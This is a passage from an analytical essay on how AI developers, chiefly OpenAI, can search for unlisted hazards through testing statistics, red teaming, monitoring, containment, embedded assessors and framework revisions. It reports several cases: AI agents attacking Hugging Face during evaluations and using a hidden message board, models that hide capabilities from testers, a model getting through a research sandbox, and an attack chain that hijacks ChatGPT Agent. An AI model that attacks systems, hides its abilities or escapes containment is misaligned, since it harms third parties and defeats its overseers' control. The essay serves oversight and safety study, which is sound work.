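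Bova and colleagues expect competition to make testing worse over time, because developers that want to release first have less time to build new tests as their models improve. They recommend dividing the testing budget between tests close to the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers. Developers may underestimate a sudden jump if they only test near the current level, and may not notice danger rising before it becomes severe if they only test for severe dangers.

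A single scale of danger can't represent combinations of capabilities. Bova and colleagues recognise that several dangers together may be worse than the same level of each alone, but they leave open how to model the relationships between them. Their model also assumes that tests never give false alarms, although a developer may respond more slowly to a real alarm after several false ones.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

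Testers can estimate how often they will find something new without knowing what it will be. The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked on a similar problem while breaking Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012).

Suppose testers have recorded 400 harmful behaviours and sorted them into kinds, and 60 of the behaviours are the only examples of their kind. Each of those 60 would be a new kind to someone who had seen only the other 399. The next behaviour the testers find is in nearly the same position as one picked at random from the 400 and compared with the rest, so it has about a 60/400, or 15%, chance of being a new kind.

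This method estimates the "missing mass", which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines as the probability that a new example is one the sample does not contain. Kinds that testers have seen many times don't affect the estimate much, because they provide little information about what remains undiscovered. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, made this argument for automated software testing, which he compared to surveying insects in a rainforest. If surveyors keep finding species that they have seen only once, many others probably remain undiscovered.

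*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a rule for deciding when to stop testing. An ordinary 95% bound is valid when testers fix the sample size in advance. If they check the bound after every result and stop as soon as it looks good, they will sometimes stop because of luck. Li and colleagues' bound allows for repeated checking, so testers can stop whenever it falls below their chosen level.

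The researchers tried the rule on 4,961 records of people working with AI coding agents. An AI judge had identified failures in these records, which the researchers grouped into 538 kinds. In simulations that drew sessions at random from the records, the chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure fell from about 15% to below 10%. Certifying that the chance was below 10% under the rule took an average of 3,045 sessions. That is a lot of testing for a modest assurance, since a service with a million sessions a day could still have tens of thousands with unfamiliar failures.

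The estimate also depends on how testers sort their findings. It is zero if they put everything under "harmful behaviour", because no kind then appears only once, and 100% if they treat every finding as unique. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) used the same method to study gaps in the data behind other machine-learning systems and found that the measured gap could grow sharply when researchers defined situations more realistically. For AI safety, a sensible approach is to count a failure as new if the developer's existing safeguards would not stop it, which is one of the definitions Li and colleagues suggest.

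Even a good estimate does not measure severity. The next new kind of failure might be a deleted file or a serious attack. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sampling cannot put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could cause unlimited damage. The estimate also covers only failures that the testers or their software recognise. A low estimate is therefore good evidence that testers have explored ordinary failures thoroughly, but weak evidence about catastrophic ones.

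### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose testers run 3,000 independent trials looking for one particular event and never see it. If its true rate were 0.1%, the chance of never seeing it in 3,000 trials would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore rule out rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence, but the event could still occur at a lower rate. In general, *n* trials without the event rule out rates above about 3/*n* at the same confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

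*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to eight widely used sets of safety tests. The largest has 2,100 prompts, too few to rule out a misbehavior rate of 0.1%. A model that misbehaves on 0.1% of harmful requests would have a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 such requests. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000 trials without misbehavior.

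According to Kaur, a perfect score on these tests is still good evidence that a model does not misbehave often. Ruling out a misbehavior rate of 1% takes only 299 clean trials, and seven of the eight sets are large enough. But a perfect score is poor evidence about a catastrophe that might follow from one response in a million, so Kaur recommends that developers publish the highest rate their results can't rule out instead of just saying that they saw no harm.

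### Changing use, attackers and related trials

The Good-Turing estimate and the rule of three both treat tests as independent samples of how people will use the model. If use changes, a good result may no longer apply. A model that gains access to email or laboratory equipment can fail in ways that were impossible during testing.

Tests can also be unrepresentative from the start. Kaur found that prompts in two popular safety benchmarks resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled a sample of 9,089 real user queries. That sample came from ordinary use, so the benchmark prompts might still resemble real attacks. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between testing and use if testers know how large it is, for example because they tested one type of task more often. But nobody knows how large the difference is for tasks that users have not yet thought of.

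Attackers choose their requests to find the rare failure, so their success rate can be far higher than the rate in a random sample. They can also keep trying. If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Related trials give less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Kaur considers prompts that come in families of 25 similar versions, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family. Roughly, 3,000 such prompts give as much evidence as about 880 independent ones, which raises the highest rate still possible from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Related trials can also distort the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of finding something new. If testers follow up each discovery with variations on it, fewer kinds appear only once,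 and the estimate comes out too low.

This bias is not always serious. Böhme tested the approach on six programs with a tool that builds on its earlier discoveries, so its tests were not independent, yet the estimates still became more accurate as testing continued. But the tool generated inputs automatically and ran for a total of 8.2 months. A human team testing an AI model for catastrophic abilities will have far fewer findings.

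Reports don't always give readers enough information to check whether trials are related. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led Claude 2 to give a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. It sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers could estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

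Skilled testers are harder to fit into these calculations. If an expert tries 100 requests, adapting each to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial because the requests depend on one another. That trial can still be very informative. If such experts would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptably safe ones, one failed attempt divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Kaur calculates that about 4,400 ordinary prompts would be needed to provide as much evidence when comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%.

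To estimate the 90% figure, developers need to have the same experts test a model that definitely has the dangerous ability, and they almost never report the result of such a check. The figure also wouldn't apply to a model that recognises tests and hides what it can do. Developers can create a milder version of this problem themselves. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) points out that they may already have adjusted a system to pass the test, in which case a clean result partly measures how well they adjusted it.

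The rule of three also applies to the record of catastrophes, with each year as one trial. In the break-even example, the unlisted triples together carry a yearly risk of about 10%. Ruling out a risk that high would take about 28 years without a catastrophe. People have used AI chatbots widely for only about four years, and by the same standard, four years without a catastrophe leave a yearly risk of up to 53% possible. The true risk may be far lower, but the record is too short to show it. More years will help only slowly, because each new generation of models has abilities that the earlier record does not cover.

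## Searching for hazards outside the list

Developers can search for hazards missing from their lists without waiting for more catastrophes to happen. OpenAI promised to do this when it first published its rules.

### What developers promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed "seeking out unknown-unknowns" as one of its five elements. The company committed to a continuous process for identifying and tracking new categories of catastrophic risk. Staff would follow outside research, watch for misuse of OpenAI's products and consider whether the list needed another category.

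In his talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Aleksander Madry, who led the team, called one of its guiding principles "paranoia". He warned that an organisation can carefully check everything it naturally thinks of and still miss something important.

OpenAI also ran a public contest for ideas about unusual but plausible risks, and gave each of the ten best entries $25,000 in credits for using its models. It judged hundreds of submissions on technical rigour, originality, clarity and the scale of the possible damage. The winners' subjects included a financial crisis in a strategically important country and interference with patients' medicine doses. About 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, but this is weaker evidence of its importance than it seems, because OpenAI had listed persuasion first among the four dangers it named when it announced the contest.

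The April 2025 version of the framework divided OpenAI's work into four activities: deciding where to focus, measuring capabilities, safeguarding against severe harm and building trust. A standing search for unknown categories was no longer a main element. OpenAI still does some of this searching when it decides where to focus, because it draws on its own research and outside experts, and reviews its tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant. The five research categories don't replace the search, because they describe abilities that OpenAI had already identified and so help with a new hazard only after somebody has noticed it.

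Other developers promise little more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most developers scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because they concentrate on predefined categories and describe no process for detecting new threats. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%.

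These scores measure written commitments, but a developer might search without having promised to, or promise to search and not do it. The researchers also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The low scores are good evidence that outsiders can't hold most developers to a search, but weaker evidence about how much developers search. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice do have a duty to look for other systemic risks, though they decide how hard to look.

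### Open-ended red teaming

In an ordinary capability test, evaluators decide beforehand which harm to look for. In open-ended red teaming, a developer gives experts access to a system, a broad goal and enough time to investigate anything that seems odd. The experts then check whether they can reproduce what they found and whether existing safeguards would stop it.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in July 2025, security specialists at CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. At first they thought other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half of the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer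 systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

A tester with a checklist might have recorded the two flaws as minor and stopped there. The specialists found the danger because they were free to keep investigating results that looked harmless. But they were security experts looking for security problems, and the danger they found was in a domain OpenAI already tracked. They probably wouldn't have noticed some users becoming emotionally dependent on the product. Finding such harms requires testers with different training, and often more time, since a dependence that takes months to develop won't appear in a week of testing.

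If two teams search separately, developers can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many hazards both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's hazards. If it also found a quarter of all hazards, there are about 60, of which the two teams have found 30. Ecologists estimate the size of wild animal populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to look in the same places, which is likely if they have similar backgrounds. Like the Good-Turing estimate, this one also covers only hazards that the testers would recognise.

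### Using one model to probe another

Human experts are scarce, so developers also use AI models as testers. The tester model proposes a task or situation and tries it on the model under test. A person or another model judges the result, and the tester then tries variations on anything surprising. It can run continuously and try far more situations than a human team could.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has teams of its strongest models continuously test the isolated systems in which it trains new ones. These teams try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they are meant to be cut off from. The method can be cheap, since one model got through AISI's own research platform for less than £150.

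In both cases, people had chosen the goal, and the models looked for unknown routes to a known kind of harm. That is useful but easier than discovering a new kind, which requires the tester to choose its own tasks and the judge to recognise a harm that nobody has described. A narrow definition of harm limits the search in the same way as the original list, while a broad one produces too many findings for people to check. Wang and colleagues' automated search flagged about 47,000 pairs of software add-ons, most of them false alarms. At ten minutes a pair, one person would need almost four working years to review them all.

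The tester may also share the blind spots of the model it is testing, especially if the same company trained both on similar data. The tester observes only what happens in the conversation or on the simulated computer, so it could miss a reply that looks harmless there but harms someone over several months.

### Watching real use

People use a product in ways its testers didn't imagine, so records of real use can reveal hazards that no test covers. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI listed ways it might learn of a safety incident: automated monitoring, reports from staff and users, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on and off its services. The variety helps because users may complain about a harm that automated monitors miss.

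New hazards are hard to find because they are rare and unfamiliar. Suppose ten of every million conversations involve a new hazard, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. Staff would receive about 1,009 alerts, and only nine would be real. They could group similar alerts, since nine similar cases are easier to notice than one, but they would still need a monitor that flags a hazard nobody had trained it to detect.

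Developers also have to decide where to monitor. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said this was because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Monitoring is supposed to catch what threat models miss, but OpenAI's choice of what to monitor was itself based on a mistaken judgement about the threat.

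An incident report is useful only if somebody learns from it. OpenAI investigates the causes of incidents and says that it may conduct a retrospective afterwards, but it doesn't commit to one. Outsiders may hear of only a few cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". This is an allegation, and the number doesn't show how many of the incidents were serious. But if it is roughly right, OpenAI had much more evidence of unexpected behaviour than one famous case.

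Even good monitoring finds a hazard only after people have been exposed to it. It works best for harms that begin small and that a developer can stop, such as the flattery introduced by an update to GPT-4o, but it can't undo harm done before the first report arrives.

### Borrowing from engineering

Engineers have ways of looking for failures before a system has run. One is the hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry that doesn't require a list of disasters to start from. A team divides a process into parts and writes down what each part should do. It then applies guide words, such as "no", "late" and "part of", to each intended action and asks what would happen if the action failed in the way each word suggests.

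A developer could apply the method to its own safety procedures. Suppose a monitor is meant to detect a test going wrong and alert staff, who then stop the test. The table applies four guide words to this procedure and compares the resulting questions with what happened at OpenAI in 2026.

| Guide word | Question | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No | What if no monitor covers this test? | OpenAI's automated monitors did not cover the evaluations |
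| Late | What if staff learn of the attack after it is over? | OpenAI detected suspicious activity eight days after the break-in began |
| Part of | What if only some of the right people know? | Leaders dealing with a damaged service did not know about the agents' message board |
| Other than | What if staff do something other than stop the test? | Staff traced an alert to the test and let it continue |

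The exercise is much easier with hindsight, and a team in early 2026 might not have taken these questions seriously. But the team could have asked any of them without predicting that agents would attack Hugging Face or try to find out how a scorer worked.

The method is still hard to apply to combinations of deviations. A system with 50 parts and ten guide words gives 500 possible deviations, which a team could work through in a few weeks, but those deviations form 124,750 pairs. The accident at Three Mile Island required such a pair, a small leak and a mistake by the operators. An AI model is also harder than a chemical plant to divide into parts with intended functions, so the method probably suits the organisation around a model better than the model itself.

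Regulators in some industries require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, because each new level of capability adds complexity that is hard to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft or a reactor.

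How far a safety case covers unlisted hazards depends on the kind of argument it uses. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three common kinds: that the model is unable to cause harm, that controls would prevent the harm even if the model were able to cause it, and that the model is unlikely to try. An argument from inability usually refers to particular harms, so it misses those left off the list. An argument from control can cover unforeseen plans if every such plan would have to get past the same barrier.

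### Releasing in stages

A developer can also limit how many people a new hazard reaches by releasing a model gradually. OpenAI moves a model from sandboxed research to use by its own staff and then to external release, and requires a safety review before each move. It planned to give Astra to a limited group first, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*.

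Small trials can miss problems that would affect many people at full scale. If a new kind of failure affects one user in 10,000 each week, a two-week trial with 1,000 people has only an 18% chance of producing any cases. A week with 100,000 users would produce about ten. If the developer went straight from the small trial to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, it could expect 80,000 cases in the first week, so an intermediate stage is very useful.

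Staged release also depends on the developer recognising harmful cases when they occur. Users in the limited trial of the GPT-4o update liked its flattery, and a larger trial with similar users would probably have had the same result. Some harms may develop too slowly to appear during any stage, and a criminal with early access has good reason to wait until the safeguards are looser. Staged release also does nothing about harm that begins during research, as the Hugging Face attack did. Once anyone can download a model, the developer can't return it to an earlier stage.

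### Assessors inside the company

Outside testers can normally examine a model but see little of how its developer trains and uses it. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* presented third-party tests as protection against blind spots. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems.

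On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four organisations that would take part. OpenAI said their access would help them find failures it might not have anticipated.

| Organisation | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | It needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what staff tell it |
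| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's task is the closest to an open-ended search. Within the selected run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, though it had proposed a much broader survey of misalignment. Transluce could find gaps in what OpenAI tests for, which might be more useful than finding another failure.

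All four projects concern how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice. None of them looks for a new risk domain, such as a kind of misuse that OpenAI doesn't track. The programme has its own short list, and a hazard outside both that list and OpenAI's could still go unnoticed.

The terms are also narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access from early December, which it says is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions.

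The main dispute is about conversations with staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance, and cannot read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. The events of June 2026 support her argument, since some OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board weeks before the attack. An assessor who had heard about it from them might have asked why the test was still running.

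OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. A company has good reasons to protect trade secrets and private data, but a list of approved employees is a poor way to find surprises. OpenAI has to guess beforehand who knows something important.

The agreements partly protect the assessors' independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research can explain publicly how the limits affected its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers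 whom OpenAI had recently fired said the company was retreating from its promise.

The assessors have not yet published results from the pilot. The best evidence so far that inside access helps comes from the Hugging Face investigation, in which outsiders reached a different explanation of the attack than OpenAI did.

### Safeguards that need no named hazard

Every kind of search will miss something, so developers also need protection against hazards they haven't found. One option is a safety margin. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as the least a model can do, since better tools or techniques may bring out more. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. If a developer requires strong safeguards well before a model reaches the level of cyber skill it considers dangerous based on its threat models, it is also protected against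 an unforeseen attack that needs somewhat less skill. The margin does not protect against hazards that don't depend on cyber skill.

Containment covers more, because a sandbox without an internet connection blocks any plan that requires contact with the outside world, including plans nobody has thought of. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and isolates them in several layers so that one failure doesn't release them.

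The layers can still fail. On 20 September 2026, a model in training got limited internet access because of a network configuration error, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since described a central control that can stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. But OpenAI's new monitors aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, so noticing a problem in order to give that instruction could take about 50 times as long as stopping the output.

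The Next Web reports that those monitors examine every token a model processes and add about 20% to the computing required. Safeguards on released models can also interrupt customers' legitimate work. These drawbacks are easier to justify for a known danger than for an unknown one, where a developer may never find out whether its safeguards prevented anything.

Containment also has to weaken as a model is put to use. OpenAI's staff can give a model they use internally access to the wider internet, company messages and code, and customers connect released models to their own systems. The company then relies more on the model's training and on monitoring. A sandbox can't prevent harm that comes from the model doing what a customer asked if nobody has recognised the request as harmful.

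A more drastic option is to limit a model's general ability. Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and show that they have adequate safeguards before going past each limit. The argument from Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, doesn't depend on a list of hazards. They argued that people could lose control even of a well-aligned system if it became far more capable than they could understand.

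It does need a measure of general ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position *i*. Better predictions give a lower perplexity. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/10, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

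Perplexity is attractive because it doesn't depend on anybody's choice of dangerous tasks. But Pachocki acknowledged that values are hard to compare between companies, and that the measure doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity while only one could carry out a long attack. OpenAI published its models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

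Competition makes all these measures harder to sustain. OpenAI said its pause had put it at a disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards. The best argument for agreeing on shared rules, even while the measurements are poor, is that they would reduce that disadvantage for the more careful company.

### Revising the list

A search is useful only if its findings can change what a developer tests and prevents. OpenAI's April 2025 rule calls for reviewing tracked categories periodically or on "significant new information", but doesn't define what is significant. The company could set some triggers in advance. In its Frontier Governance Framework, it already commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Any of those conditions could automatically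 trigger a review. Other sensible triggers would be a near miss that no threat model describes, or a new kind of access, such as connecting models to laboratory equipment.

A trigger should start a review rather than automatically add a domain to the list. Otherwise the list would grow with every odd result, and developers could no longer give each domain the attention that makes a short list useful. For the same reason, they need a way to remove domains that turn out not to matter.

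At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, which executives can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decisions. Those executives are also responsible for the company's release dates, which adding a new domain could delay. Independent checks are rare across the industry. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve developers a score of zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero. OpenAI says outside organisations will help revise its framework. If they can put a hazard on the agenda and publish the company's reasons for rejecting it, they could correct some of the bias that comes from executives' responsibility for release dates, without taking over the decision.

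Outsiders also need to see when a revision weakens the rules. Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 version, OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI published a change log with that version and gave its reasons for dropping persuasion, so readers could dispute those reasons. Stelling and colleagues found other cases where developers weakened commitments without clear justification.

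Framework revisions have been slow compared with the pace of the technology. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, revised it 16 months later, and announced the next rewrite 16 months after that, on 18 August 2026. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows about tenfold in 16 months. Even with yearly reviews, it would grow nearly sixfold between them. Developers could move faster by adding a provisional domain with temporary safeguards and working out its thresholds later. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a similar fast-track process for emergencies, run by the Safety Advisory Group.

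The August rewrite of OpenAI's safety rules came after the Hugging Face breach, though Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company described its new safety measures as more than a reaction to it. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the existing framework to rate Astra. It has since changed much of its practice, including how it isolates, monitors and reviews models in training. In September, it said it was working on a framework to codify its guidelines for safety cases.

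OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by the beginning of December 2026. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether long-range autonomy will get its own threshold, whether the new rules will cover groups of agents, or whether OpenAI will again commit to searching for unknown categories of risk.
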